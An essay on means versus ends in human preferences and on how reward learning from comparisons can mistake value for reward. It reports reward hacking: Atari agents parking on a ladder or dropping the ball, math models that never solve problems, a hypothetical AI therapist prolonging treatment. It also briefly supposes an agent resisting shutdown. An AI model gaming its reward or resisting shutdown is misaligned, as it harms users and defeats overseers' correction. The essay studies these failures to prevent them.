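A person can want something because it is one way of realizing what they want for its own sake. Philosophers call this a realizer desire, and Arpaly and Schroeder discuss such desires in *In Praise of Desire*. These preferences are neither basic nor for a means to anything. Suppose a drunk is shouting outside at night, and you want to yell at him. You also want to be a civil and tolerant person, so you want to hold your tongue. Holding your tongue is itself civil behaviour. It doesn't bring about civility later on in the way that exercise brings about health.

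Alice's letter to the applicant could be a means to something she wants or an instance of it. If she chose the gentle draft to spare the applicant's feelings, the letter was a means, and it failed if the post office lost it. If she chose it because she wants to act kindly, writing and sending it was already a kind act, whatever happened to it afterwards. She may well have had both reasons.

Preferences for instances, like instrumental ones, depend on a belief. If Alice came to think that the gentle letter was patronising, she would no longer see it as an instance of kindness and would want a different letter. An assistant can therefore look for substitutes in both cases, but the substitutes differ. If Alice wants to spare the applicant's feelings, the assistant could arrange for somebody else to break the news. That would not help if she wants to act kindly herself.

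Arpaly and Schroeder hold that intrinsic desires are states of the brain that commonly cause impulses to act and many feelings, and that commonly affect attention and learning. In an earlier theory, Schroeder identified desire with the brain's use of certain representations to drive learning from reward. On a view like this, neuroscientists could in principle determine what a person wants for its own sake. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire points out, it also implies that a creature could want sunny days without feeling anything about them or doing anything to bring them about, which many people would not call wanting.

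### Writing the difference into a formula

A utility function leaves out these distinctions, just as it left out whether Alice ate vegetables for their taste or for her health. Schwarz treats the omission as deliberate in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Even if 23 separate factors motivated people, the model would still summarize them in one utility function.

One way to recover the structure is to build utility up from its parts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a buyer who scores each flat's size, location and cost, and suggests adding up the scores. The philosopher Paul Weirich has a general theory of this kind, in which the parts are "basic intrinsic attitudes". These are desires and aversions towards things in themselves that don't rest on other such desires or aversions. Someone who wants health and wisdom for their own sake also wants the combination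 for its own sake, but that desire isn't basic because it rests on the other two.

Suppose health is worth 10 to a person, wisdom 6 and pain −4. A life with health and pain but no wisdom is then worth 6, and a life with all three is worth 12. Counting "health and wisdom" as a further item worth 16 would count the same goods twice. For the same reason, exercise that she wants only for her health adds nothing to the total.

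Weirich (2015), in *Intrinsic Utility's Compositionality*, considers the whole world that would result from each option a person could choose. He argues that the intrinsic utility of such a world is compositional, meaning that it depends on the utilities of its parts, when the parts are the option's consequences and everything else. If the utilities of the parts add up to the utility of the whole, whatever two options have in common cancels out, and the person only has to compare what each would change.

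Adding up the values of an outcome's parts requires each part to be worth the same whatever accompanies it. A diner who wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup breaks this rule, because no fixed scores for the wines make white better in one case and worse in the other. We can make the values add up again by supposing that she wants, for its own sake, a wine that suits the soup. That may be the right account of her preferences, but we reached it by looking for one that would make the values add up.

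de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, puts the link between means and ends into the formula itself. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome *o* is

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ),

where *r*(*o*) is what *o* is worth to her in itself, and the sum covers the outcomes *x*ᵢ that *o* affects. The impact of *o* on an outcome *x* is the expected value with respect to *x* if *o* happens, minus the same quantity if *o* doesn't happen:

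Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*) P(*x* | *o*) + V(not *x*) P(not *x* | *o*)] − [V(*x*) P(*x* | not *o*) + V(not *x*) P(not *x* | not *o*)].

Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −100 and no flu a value of 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 0.4 to 0.1. She dislikes the needle, so being vaccinated is worth −5 in itself. The impact on flu is (−100 × 0.1) − (−100 × 0.4) = 30, so the total is 30 − 5 = 25. For a woman who knows she is immune, the risk is 0 with or without the vaccine, so the impact is 0 and vaccination is worth −5 because of the needle. The two women have different beliefs about their own bodies but may have exactly the same basic preferences.

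De Font-Reaulx contrasts this with the value of a state in models of step-by-step decisions, which includes everything expected to follow. To see the difference, suppose the vaccine gives complete protection:

| | Value of being vaccinated | Value of not being vaccinated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not immune | −5 | −40 | +35 |
| Already immune | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The ordinary value of being vaccinated is the same for both women, since neither will get flu afterwards. The last column gives De Font-Reaulx's number. Anyone who knows the ordinary values of both states can work it out by subtraction, so his formula leads to the same choices. It adds a number for the vaccination's own contribution and a record of where that contribution comes from.

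### Two corrections and a double count

The simple formula can go wrong when an outcome is a sign of something else. Suppose Miriam also doesn't want her new neighbour to catch flu (−100 again), and she thinks there is an even chance that he is a nurse. She believes nurses have a 0.6 risk of flu without the vaccine and 0.3 with it, while other people have a 0.2 risk without it and 0.1 with it. She also believes nine in ten nurses get vaccinated but only one in ten other people do.

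If Miriam learns that the neighbour is vaccinated, he is probably a nurse, and his risk is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28. If she learns that he isn't, his risk is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. The formula then gives his vaccination a value of −4, although she believes the vaccine halves everyone's risk.

De Font-Reaulx's appendix corrects this with an operator introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The formula should use P(flu | do(*o*)), the probability of flu if someone stepped in and vaccinated the neighbour, instead of P(flu | *o*), the probability of flu given that he is vaccinated. Stepping in changes only what follows from the vaccination, so the probability that he is a nurse is still 0.5. His risk of flu is then 0.2 with the vaccine and 0.4 without it, and his vaccination is worth +20 to Miriam.

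The appendix also replaces these conditional probabilities with the probability that if the neighbour were vaccinated, he would get flu. A conditional probability can be high without any causal connection, as with the probability that the sun will rise given that he is vaccinated. In a standard causal model, where the do operator has removed misleading associations, the two versions normally give the same number, so the change mainly affects what the formula means. An instrumental preference depends on what the person thinks would happen, not on which events tend to occur together.

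The sum also has to cover only the outcomes that *o* affects directly. Suppose flu is worth −60 in itself and always costs Miriam a week's pay that she would otherwise certainly keep, a loss worth −40. The full value of flu is then −100, so the vaccine's impact is 30, as before. If we also add the vaccine's impact on her pay, 0.3 × 40 = 12, we count the pay twice and get 42. Weirich avoids this by adding up only basic attitudes.

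Neither correction covers wanting one thing as an instance of another. An arrow in a causal network means that one event causes another, but holding your tongue is itself civil behaviour, not a cause of it. The formula could treat its civility as part of *r*(*o*), but then the record would no longer show that some other civil response would also have satisfied you.

### Can the structure predict preferences nobody has seen?

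De Font-Reaulx wants the formula to solve what he calls the value generalization problem. An AI can observe a person's attitude to only a small share of the things she cares about. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run from a scorpion, for example, but he wants none in his bedroom. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, wants the same. He infers this from other things the cousin probably wants, such as health. An AI could reason the same way about catastrophes that have never happened, for which no data on people's choices can exist.

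He argues for this without reporting an experiment of his own, but he cites many neuroscience studies in which calculations of expected value best explain motivation. These studies support the claim that people's preferences have this structure, but they don't settle whether an outsider could redo the calculation for a particular person. The outsider would need to know her basic preferences, how strong they are, and what she believes.

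Miriam's choice depends heavily on both her beliefs and the strength of her preferences. If she believed that the vaccine raised her risk of flu from 0.4 to 0.5, it would be worth −10 − 5 = −15, though her basic preferences were unchanged. If she considered flu a minor nuisance, worth −10, the vaccine would be worth 3 − 5 = −2, and she would skip it. Preferences about the scorpion and the catastrophe are much easier to predict, because the harm is so great that no modest error about strengths or beliefs would change the answer. But a system that knew only that people want to stay alive and unhurt would get those cases right too. The formula would be more useful for outcomes with moderate effects on several wants, such as a new kind of job, where such errors matter.

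The structure also can't predict a new basic preference. No fact about Alice's health or her work determines whether she will enjoy a fruit she has never tasted. De Font-Reaulx notes that Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands people will like from data on other listeners, but he expects such methods to fail for very personal situations and unprecedented events. An assistant would probably need both statistics to predict tastes and causal reasoning to predict consequences. Neither would help much with people who have no settled preference until somebody asks them.

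De Font-Reaulx raises, but leaves open, the question of whether to act on a preference that rests on a false belief, even if the preference is predicted correctly. For example, if a man values smoking only because he thinks it barely affects his health, the formula gives smoking a positive value, but the value would be negative if his beliefs were accurate.

### Chains that loop or never end

Hume thought the chain of reasons had to end because it couldn't go on forever, but it could instead run in a circle. A man might want health so that he can earn money, and money so that he can pay for healthcare.

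De Font-Reaulx's formula shows what such a circle can and can't do. Suppose being healthy raises the man's chance of having money by 0.5, having money raises his chance of being healthy by 0.4, and the absence of either is worth 0. If he wants neither for its own sake, then

V(health) = 0.5 × V(money) and V(money) = 0.4 × V(health).

Together these equations give V(health) = 0.2 × V(health), which is true only if health is worth 0, and then money is worth 0 too. Now suppose that health is also worth 8 in itself. The first equation becomes V(health) = 8 + 0.5 × V(money), so health is worth 10 and money is worth 4. The circle can increase the value of the things in it, but only if the man wants something for its own sake. The exception is a circle in which each thing guarantees the next and nothing else could bring it about. Any equal values then fit, so we can't tell from the formula whether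 the man wants anything at all.

A chain could also continue without end. Parents in a small community might teach their children its language only so that the children can teach theirs, and so on forever. If each link is less than certain and nobody wants the language for anything else, the same reasoning gives a value of 0, unless we allow the value to grow without limit in later generations. More plausibly, the parents also enjoy speaking the language or think it matters in itself.

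The American philosopher John Dewey had a different objection to fixed ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value, he thought that the solution to one problem becomes the source of another, so an end in one context is a means in another. That is a good reason not to treat a list of someone's ends as permanent, but it doesn't show that she has no ends at a given time.

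Monroe Beardsley denied that anything has intrinsic value. Even if something did, he argued, nobody could know it, so the idea could play no part in our reasoning. The encyclopedia replies that things may have a property even if nobody can tell that they have it. This answers Beardsley on what exists, but it helps less if someone has to act on another person's preferences, because she couldn't use a basic preference that no one could detect.

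### Means that turn into ends

In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a motive can outlive the purpose it first served, and called this functional autonomy. One of his examples is a former sailor who longs for the sea. He may have learned to love it while struggling to earn a living, but the longing persists even if he is now a wealthy banker. Another is a miser who learned thrift when he was poor and keeps saving money he will never need.

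If Allport is right, how a preference began doesn't settle whether it is basic now. The sailor once valued going to sea only for its effect on his income. In the formula, its own worth *r* was 0 and has since risen. This fits how people acquire other ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire remarks that nobody is born wanting the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win. Some fans come to want it for its own sake.

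A sceptic can explain such cases without new ends. The sailor may want the company he had on board, or to feel young again, in which case the sea is still a means, though to something other than wages. The miser may be acting out of habit. Habit alone seems a poor explanation of the sailor, who would have to plan and spend money to return to sea, but it could explain a man who merely keeps switching off the lights. The survival test can't distinguish the miser's habit from a real love of money, because both would continue after he learned that the money was no use to him.

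### Does the line depend on the description?

Whether a preference counts as basic can also depend on the list of outcomes. If the list contains only goods in a shop, nearly every preference on it is instrumental, because people want most goods for what they can do with them. If each entry is a complete life, every preference on the list is basic, because a complete life already includes anything it could be a means to. One economist could describe Miriam as wanting vaccination as a means to health, while another could list "vaccinated and free of flu" as a single outcome, which doesn't separate the means from the end.

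One reply is that although the observer chooses the list, Miriam's reasons don't depend on that choice. Both economists should agree that she would refuse the vaccine if she were immune, and a description that gets this wrong is a worse description of her. By this standard, the finer list is better because it separates vaccination from flu.

The reply is less helpful where the difference has no such consequences. Suppose Alice eats vegetables because she likes their taste. We could describe eating them as a means to having the taste, as an instance of tasting something good, or as the thing she wants in itself. On the first two descriptions, any food with exactly the same taste would satisfy her. On the third, she would turn it down if it weren't made of vegetables. Her attitude to an imitation could therefore rule out either the third description or the other two, but it can't distinguish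 the first from the second. An assistant that cooks for her wouldn't need to distinguish them.

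## What goes wrong when a means is recorded as an end?

If an assistant cooks Alice a single dinner, it hardly matters whether it has recorded vegetables as something she enjoys or as something she eats for her health. She gets vegetables either way. Recording a means as an end matters more when a system keeps maximising the recorded reward, because it may supply the means repeatedly without ever achieving the end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the Alice example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They trace the mistake to a common way of learning from choices and prove that a small amount of it can lead to the worst possible result.

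### Two models of the same choice

A system that learns rewards from a person's comparisons of partial trajectories, or clips, needs a model of how she scores a clip. Take a clip that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on up to *s*ₙ, and leave out discounting. The usual model, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, scores it by its partial return:

*r*(*s*₀) + *r*(*s*₁) + … + *r*(*s*ₙ).

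Marklund and Van Roy instead count the last state at its value, which gives the bootstrapped return:

*r*(*s*₀) + … + *r*(*s*ₙ₋₁) + V(*s*ₙ).

In both models, if one clip scores *d* more than the other, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). That probability is 50 per cent for a lead of 0, 73 per cent for a lead of 1, and 95 per cent for a lead of 3.

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot that loses a point for every step it takes before it reaches a treasure. In one clip the robot takes a single step away from the treasure, and in another it takes two steps towards it. The first clip has the better partial return, −1 against −2, but most people would pick the second. Someone who thought the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other, near the treasure, might reasonably pick the first. The choice depends on what the person expects to happen after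 the clip ends. Similarly, a chess player may prefer clips in which she captures the queen only because she expects to go on and win.

Now suppose that people score clips by bootstrapped return, but the system assumes they use partial return. Marklund and colleagues consider the simplest comparisons, between two one-step clips that start in the same state *s* and end in *a* or *b*. A person scores these clips *r*(*s*) + V(*a*) and *r*(*s*) + V(*b*). The *r*(*s*) cancels, so her choices depend only on V(*a*) − V(*b*). The system fits the same choices with a difference in reward between *a* and *b*. With unlimited data, the best fit makes the difference in recorded reward equal to the difference in value. If chains of such comparisons connect all the states, the recorded reward of every state is therefore its value plus a constant (their Theorem 2).

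Suppose Alice values the taste of ice cream at 2 and the taste of vegetables at 0, but expects a later benefit worth 3 from eating vegetables. Vegetables are worth 3 to her in total and ice cream 2, so she picks vegetables 73 per cent of the time. The system records that she values eating vegetables for its own sake 1 more than eating ice cream, when she values it 2 less. An assistant with this record has no reason to look for a healthy ice cream, which would be worth 5 to her.

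The opposite mismatch does no harm. If people score clips by partial return but the system assumes bootstrapped return, the system can fit their choices by setting every V to 0, and it still finds the right rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove, under two axioms, that a system that correctly assumes bootstrapped return recovers the person's goals even if her beliefs are wrong. A system that wrongly assumes partial return can rank two actions in the wrong order if the clips it compares show the worse action leading to a good state.

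### The slope and the summit

Marklund and colleagues used an example with three states to test whether recording value as reward is harmless, as it may seem to be because a valuable state usually leads to something good. They call the states the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, which we can picture as a climber's days in the valley, on the slope and at the summit. A day in the valley is worth 0, a day on the slope −1, and a day at the summit 20. Each day in the valley, she has a 1-in-15 chance of weather good enough to start climbing. From the slope she can go on to the summit or stay where she is, and from the summit she always returns to the valley.

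Her best plan is to climb whenever she can. A round then takes 17 days on average, 15 in the valley and one each on the slope and at the summit. Each round earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the plan earns 19/17, or about 1.12, per day.

Because the climbing goes on for ever without discounting, total reward is infinite, and Marklund and colleagues use relative value instead. It measures how far the rewards from a given state onwards exceed the long-run average. Each state's relative value equals its own reward, minus 19/17, plus the expected relative value of the next state. If we set the valley's value at 0, the equation for the valley is

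0 = 0 − 19/17 + (1/15) × V(slope) + (14/15) × 0,

so V(slope) = 15 × 19/17 = 285/17, or about 16.76. The summit leads back to the valley, so V(summit) = 20 − 19/17 = 321/17, or about 18.88. The slope is the least pleasant of the three places, but its value is close to the summit's because the summit comes next.

Marklund and colleagues say that a recorded reward conflates reward and value if, apart from its zero and unit, it equals

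(1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation. Here is the climber's case with β at 13 per cent:

| State | Reward | Relative value | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | −1 | 16.76 | 1.31 |
| Summit | 20 | 18.88 | 19.85 |

An assistant that plans her days by the recorded reward will keep her on the slope forever. This happens even though the summit's recorded reward is still far higher than the slope's, and the slope's is off by little more than 2. Staying on the slope earns a recorded 1.31 a day, while climbing whenever possible earns (1.31 + 19.85)/17 = 1.24. Her real reward for staying there is −1 a day, the lowest any plan could give her.

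At 12 per cent, the slope has a recorded reward of 1.13 against 1.24 for the rounds, so the assistant still chooses the best plan. It switches to the slope at about 12.6 per cent, with no gradual decline beforehand to warn anyone. She can spend at most one day in 17 at the summit but every day on the slope, so the assistant chooses the slope as soon as its recorded reward exceeds a sixteenth of the summit's.

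Solving for the switching point with other numbers shows what makes the example fragile:

| Reward at the summit | Daily chance of leaving the valley | Conflation needed to keep her on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 15 | 12.6% |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 6.1% |
| 200 | 1 in 15 | 7.6% |
| 200 | 1 in 100 | 1.5% |

If the summit is worth 20, the switching point stays above 5 per cent however rarely she can leave the valley. If her chance of leaving is 1 in 15, it stays above 7 per cent however good the summit is. It approaches zero only when the summit's reward becomes very large and her chance of leaving becomes very small. Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues covers this limit. For any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, every plan that maximises the recorded reward earns −1 if the summit's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the valley is small enough.

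They point to two features that make an environment vulnerable. Some states, like the summit, offer high reward but can't be visited often. Others, like the slope, offer high value and can be visited often, but give a reward well below the average. An assistant with the flawed record would keep the climber at the summit if she could live there, and it couldn't keep her on the slope if she were unable to stop there.

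Real comparisons could produce a degree of conflation far above 13 per cent. With one-step clips, Theorem 2 implies that it is 100 per cent, and the recorded reward for the slope is 16.76 higher than the valley's. Marklund and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that the climber then stays on the slope even if the summit is worth only about 1.08. With longer clips, they expect some mixture of reward and value.

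Both theorems about learning assume unlimited data, which is a strong assumption here. A climber who followed the model would pick the valley over the slope about once in 19 million comparisons, so no real data set could establish that the gap between them is 16.76. But the result doesn't depend on the exact gap. She would pick the summit over the slope 89 per cent of the time, so a real data set could show that the summit is about 2.1 better. The assistant then keeps her on the slope even if it records the slope as only 0.15 better than the valley.

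The definition of conflation is also strict, because it requires the same β in every state. Marklund and colleagues say that real learned rewards are unlikely to have this exact form. The climber's case doesn't depend on that form, since any error that raises the slope's reward above a sixteenth of the summit's does the same damage. It is harder to say whether many real environments resemble hers, and Marklund and colleagues have no general theorem about it.

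### Ladders, balls and a therapist

Their main evidence from practice is an older experiment. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine video games without seeing the score. The agents learned from demonstrations and from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program compared the clips and preferred the one with the higher game score. In others, human contractors made the comparisons.

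Ibarz and colleagues then froze some of the finished reward models and trained new agents on them. In three games, the agents found ways to raise the recorded reward while the real score collapsed. In one of these, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add that a video of the run shows a high recorded reward as the agent moves up the ladder. The game has both of the climber's features, because the player can finish the level only once but can stand on the ladder indefinitely.

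The judge probably wasn't looking ahead in this case, because the frozen models seem to have come from runs in which the program compared the clips and counted only the points inside each one. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing in the recorded rewards. A clip that earns points also contains the moments before them, and a comparison between whole clips doesn't show which moment earned the points. So a system could learn to reward the ladder even if the judge scored every clip by partial return.

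The contractors' judgments are a clearer example. Ibarz and colleagues told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball, which is a means of scoring, over scoring itself. The agents trained on these judgments sometimes let the ball drop, because the restart gave them an easy hit. In both games they did clearly worse than agents trained on the program's comparisons.

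Ibarz and colleagues found lasting failures of this kind only when they stopped collecting comparisons. When judges kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark down each trick as it appeared. That worked for simple games in which anybody could see that the agent was stuck, but it would be less reliable when the means looks like progress.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a company that trains an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder on people's choices between transcripts of professional sessions. In exposure therapy, a therapist provokes a patient's urge, such as the urge to keep washing their hands or checking their locks, and asks the patient to resist it, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. The people choosing like to see a patient hold out for a minute because they expect a cure to follow, but the system records the minute as good in itself. A cured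 patient stops coming, so the system can collect the reward for a cure only once, but it could go on setting one-minute exercises for years and collect a reward for each.

A patient who never improved might also stop coming, which would limit the damage. The company would presumably notice too, and correct the reward for short exercises. Marklund and colleagues worry that the system might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own correction.

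They apply the same reasoning to a person who wants an agent to shut itself down. The familiar concern is that the agent will resist because staying on helps it reach almost any goal. If it records steps towards shutting down as rewarding in themselves, it also has a reason to stay on so that it can keep taking those steps.

### When rewarding the steps helps

Designers often reward means on purpose, since an agent rewarded only at the end may take a long time to find out what leads there. Ibarz and colleagues saw a likely benefit of this in one game, Beamrider, where agents trained on the contractors' comparisons beat agents trained on the program's. The researchers think the contractors' choices contained hints about how to play.

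Rewarding a means can harm or help the training of language models that solve mathematics problems. A correct step in a solution is a means to a correct answer, and developers can train a separate model to score each step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that training collapsed when they added up the step scores, as is usual. Steps that consisted only of thinking about the problem scored well, while attempts to solve it often contained errors and lost points, so the model learned to think about the problem and never solve it. When they counted only the worst step's score, extra good steps added nothing, and the models did about as well as models rewarded only for correct final answers, in about 30 per cent as many training steps.

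In *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025), models trained on ordinary step scores produced long, repetitive text while their accuracy fell. The researchers replaced these scores with a reward based on how each step changes the estimated chance of reaching a correct answer, a form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. Models trained this way scored 77.8 per cent on one set of problems, against 76.2 per cent for models rewarded for final answers alone. On the 2024 questions from an American mathematics competition, the scores were 43.3 and 30.0 per cent, but there were only 30 questions, so the gap is 13 correct answers against 9. Both studies used small models that are old by late-2026 standards, but the problem persists. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system rewarded for steps that merely look plausible may learn to sound correct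 while becoming less reliable.

These fixes work because they stop an agent from collecting more reward by repeating a step. For the climber, this means rewarding her for getting closer to the summit, not for being on the slope. One way is to score each action by its advantage, which is its expected result minus that of the best available action. Going on from the slope has an advantage of 0, and staying there has one of −1 − 19/17, or about −2.12. An assistant that maximised these numbers would keep her climbing.

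*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers people whose choices follow advantages while the system assumes they follow partial return. The system then records advantages as rewards. This also confuses means with ends, but it preserves the best policies if the numbers are exact. Marklund and colleagues note that agents did poorly in experiments where the numbers were approximate. The method also depends on the person's beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot can leave the grid and reappear beside the treasure will teach it to walk into the wall.

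A designer can also keep a rough reward and correct it where it fails. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) trains an agent on a rough reward and compares its behaviour with that of a safe reference policy. Where the rough reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse behaviour. The climber would compare a life on the slope with an ordinary series of climbs and prefer the climbs, which would lower the slope's recorded reward. Because the method compares whole trajectories instead of clips, the person has little left to anticipate, so partial and bootstrapped return should nearly agree. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But a program generated those comparisons from the true reward, so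 the tests don't show how well the method would work with people.

### An end recorded as a means

The reverse error is to record something a person wants for its own sake as a means. If Alice loves vegetables but her assistant records that she eats them only for her health, it may serve her fortified ice cream instead.

The error can have much worse results than a bad dessert. Suppose a family eats together most evenings. The dinner provides 4 units of nutrition, each worth 1 to them, and company worth 6, for a total of 10. If they ate separately, they would have snacks with 3 units of nutrition, worth 3, so they prefer the dinner by 7. An assistant that sees the dinner only as a way of getting fed has to attribute this whole margin to one extra unit of nutrition, so it concludes that each unit is worth 7. If somebody then offers to deliver a meal with 5 units to each person's desk, the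 assistant scores the desk meals at 35 and the dinner at 28, and recommends the desk meals. The desk meals are worth only 5 to the family, half as much as the dinner.

The assistant's record explained the family's choices perfectly until the desk meals became available. An end that has been recorded as a means is safe only until someone finds a more efficient way to get what it supposedly leads to. Better technology makes this error more dangerous because it provides more substitutes.

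A helper can make this error even when it correctly identifies where a preference came from. Marklund and colleagues mention research on evolved rewards, which explains why animals seem to have built-in desires for food and play although these only indirectly help them pass on their genes. Evolution may have turned the pleasure of eating together from a means of reproduction into an end. The family wants that pleasure whatever its origin, and an assistant that traced it back to reproductive success and looked for a better way to achieve that would be serving something they may not care about.

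Guarding against one error can cause the other. Suppose a second climber loves the slope, and a day there is worth 2 to her instead of −1. Climbing whenever possible now earns (2 + 20)/17, or about 1.29 a day, while staying on the slope earns 2. A designer who had learned from the first climber to distrust any reward for the slope would keep sending the second one to the summit, and she would lose about 0.7 a day. Both women prefer the slope to the valley, so that preference alone isn't enough for an assistant to determine whether to let its climber stay on the slope.

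## Can choices alone show which preferences are basic?

An assistant that watched the two climbers for a few weeks could tell them apart, because one goes on to the summit whenever she can and the other stays on the slope. Other people can want different things but always behave the same way, so the assistant could not tell them apart however long it watched.

Ben and Clara both like walking to the same chapel. One day's walk takes them from home to an inn, and another takes them from the inn to the chapel, where the trip ends. Each discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 a day. Ben gets a reward of 10 for reaching the chapel and nothing for anything else. Clara gets 4.5 for reaching the inn and 5 for reaching the chapel. She becomes restless at the inn, so she gets −0.5 for every extra day there, and she hates giving up, so she gets −5 for going back home from the inn.

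For Ben the inn is only a means, while Clara also values reaching it for its own sake. But every plan has the same total for both of them:

| Plan | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the chapel | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Spend an extra day at the inn, then go on | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.1 |
| Stay at the inn for ever | 0 | 4.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0 |
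| Reach the inn, go back and stay home | 0 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 |
| Never set out | 0 | 0 |

The totals also match for gambles between plans, so Ben and Clara will take the same risks with the weather. No choice they make on this route can show which of them enjoys reaching the inn.

### Rewards that cancel out

Clara's rewards are Ben's after potential shaping. To shape a reward function, we give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which must be 0 wherever the story ends. We then add

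γ × Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for every step from a state *s* to a state *s*′. Here the inn has a potential of 5, and home and the chapel have 0. The step from home to the inn gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the step from the inn to the chapel loses 5, which turns Ben's 10 into Clara's 5. An extra day at the inn gains 4.5 and loses 5, which leaves −0.5. Going back home loses 5.

On any route, the potential a walker gains by arriving somewhere cancels with the potential she loses on the next step. This leaves only the potential of the starting point, which is the same for every plan.

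Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping as a way to give a learning program hints. They proved that shaping never changes which policy is best. They also proved that essentially any other addition to the reward may make a worse policy look best, unless we know more about the environment. They traced some well-known bugs in earlier schemes to such additions.

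The match between Clara and Ben depends on Clara's dislike of waiting at the inn. Suppose Dora has Clara's rewards except that she doesn't mind waiting there. Staying at the inn for ever is worth 4.5 to her and never setting out is worth 0, while Ben ranks the two equally. If a landslide blocked the road beyond the inn, Dora would still walk to the inn, but Ben would have no reason to.

Clara's choices don't show whether she wants to reach the inn for its own sake. Her 4.5 may be better described as pleasure from the chapel, counted early and subtracted again if she stays or turns back. An assistant doesn't need to know which description is right as long as the route and her patience stay the same, because any plan that is good for Ben is then equally good for Clara.

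### What each kind of data leaves open

A reward function is partially identifiable if even unlimited data would be consistent with several candidates. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which candidates remain for several kinds of data, assuming that the person behaves exactly as the system's model predicts.

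| What the system observes | What it still can't determine |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions best |
| Noisily rational actions, where worse actions are rarer | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps that no trajectory reaches |
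| Error-free choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same, and the unit of measurement |
| Noisy comparisons of clips, scored by partial return | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Choices reveal the least about which preferences are basic when people make no mistakes. Dora's best plan, like Ben's, is to go straight to the chapel, so their walks look the same if neither makes mistakes. If they do make mistakes, they make them at different rates. Suppose the only options at the inn are to go on or to stay another day. Going on is better by 1 for Ben (10 against 9) and by 0.5 for Dora (5 against 4.5). With the usual formula for noisy choice, Ben stays 27 per cent of the time and Dora 38 per cent. Going on is also better by 1 for Clara (5 against 4), so she stays 27 per cent of the time, as Ben does.

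Noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones, because the rate of mistakes shows how much the person cares about the difference between the options. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data to measure it.

Choices between clips may not distinguish Ben from Clara, because people seem to judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. In the last row of the table, a clip of the walk to the inn has a partial return of 0 for Ben and 4.5 for Clara, so their choices could differ if they judged clips by partial return alone. If they also add the discounted value of being at the inn, the clip is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 to Ben and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 to Clara.

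Even a fair comparison of walks that start in different places can't distinguish some people with different basic preferences. Suppose Fred dislikes travelling, so he gets −0.5 for each day that doesn't bring him to the chapel and 5 when he arrives. His totals are all exactly 5 lower than Ben's, whether the walk starts at home or at the inn. They therefore rank every walk in the same order, even though Ben wants to be at the chapel and Fred largely wants the journey to be over.

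### Changing the setting

Eva takes a bus that is on time half the time. She may value arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 0, so the bus is a means. Or she may enjoy the ride itself and value it at 5 whether or not the bus is on time. The bus is worth 5 to her on average in both cases, so she makes the same choices. Whether she values the bus as a means or for itself is therefore the second thing we can't learn from noisily rational actions.

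A more reliable bus would help show whether Eva wants to be punctual or enjoys the ride. If the bus were on time nine times out of ten, it would be worth 9 to her in the first case and still 5 in the second. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who can choose the environments in which to watch someone. If the observer can make any action lead anywhere, they can recover that person's reward function as fully as theory allows, and the number of experiments they need grows only logarithmically. If they must pick from a fixed list of environments, they do nearly as well as possible by always trying the most informative one next.

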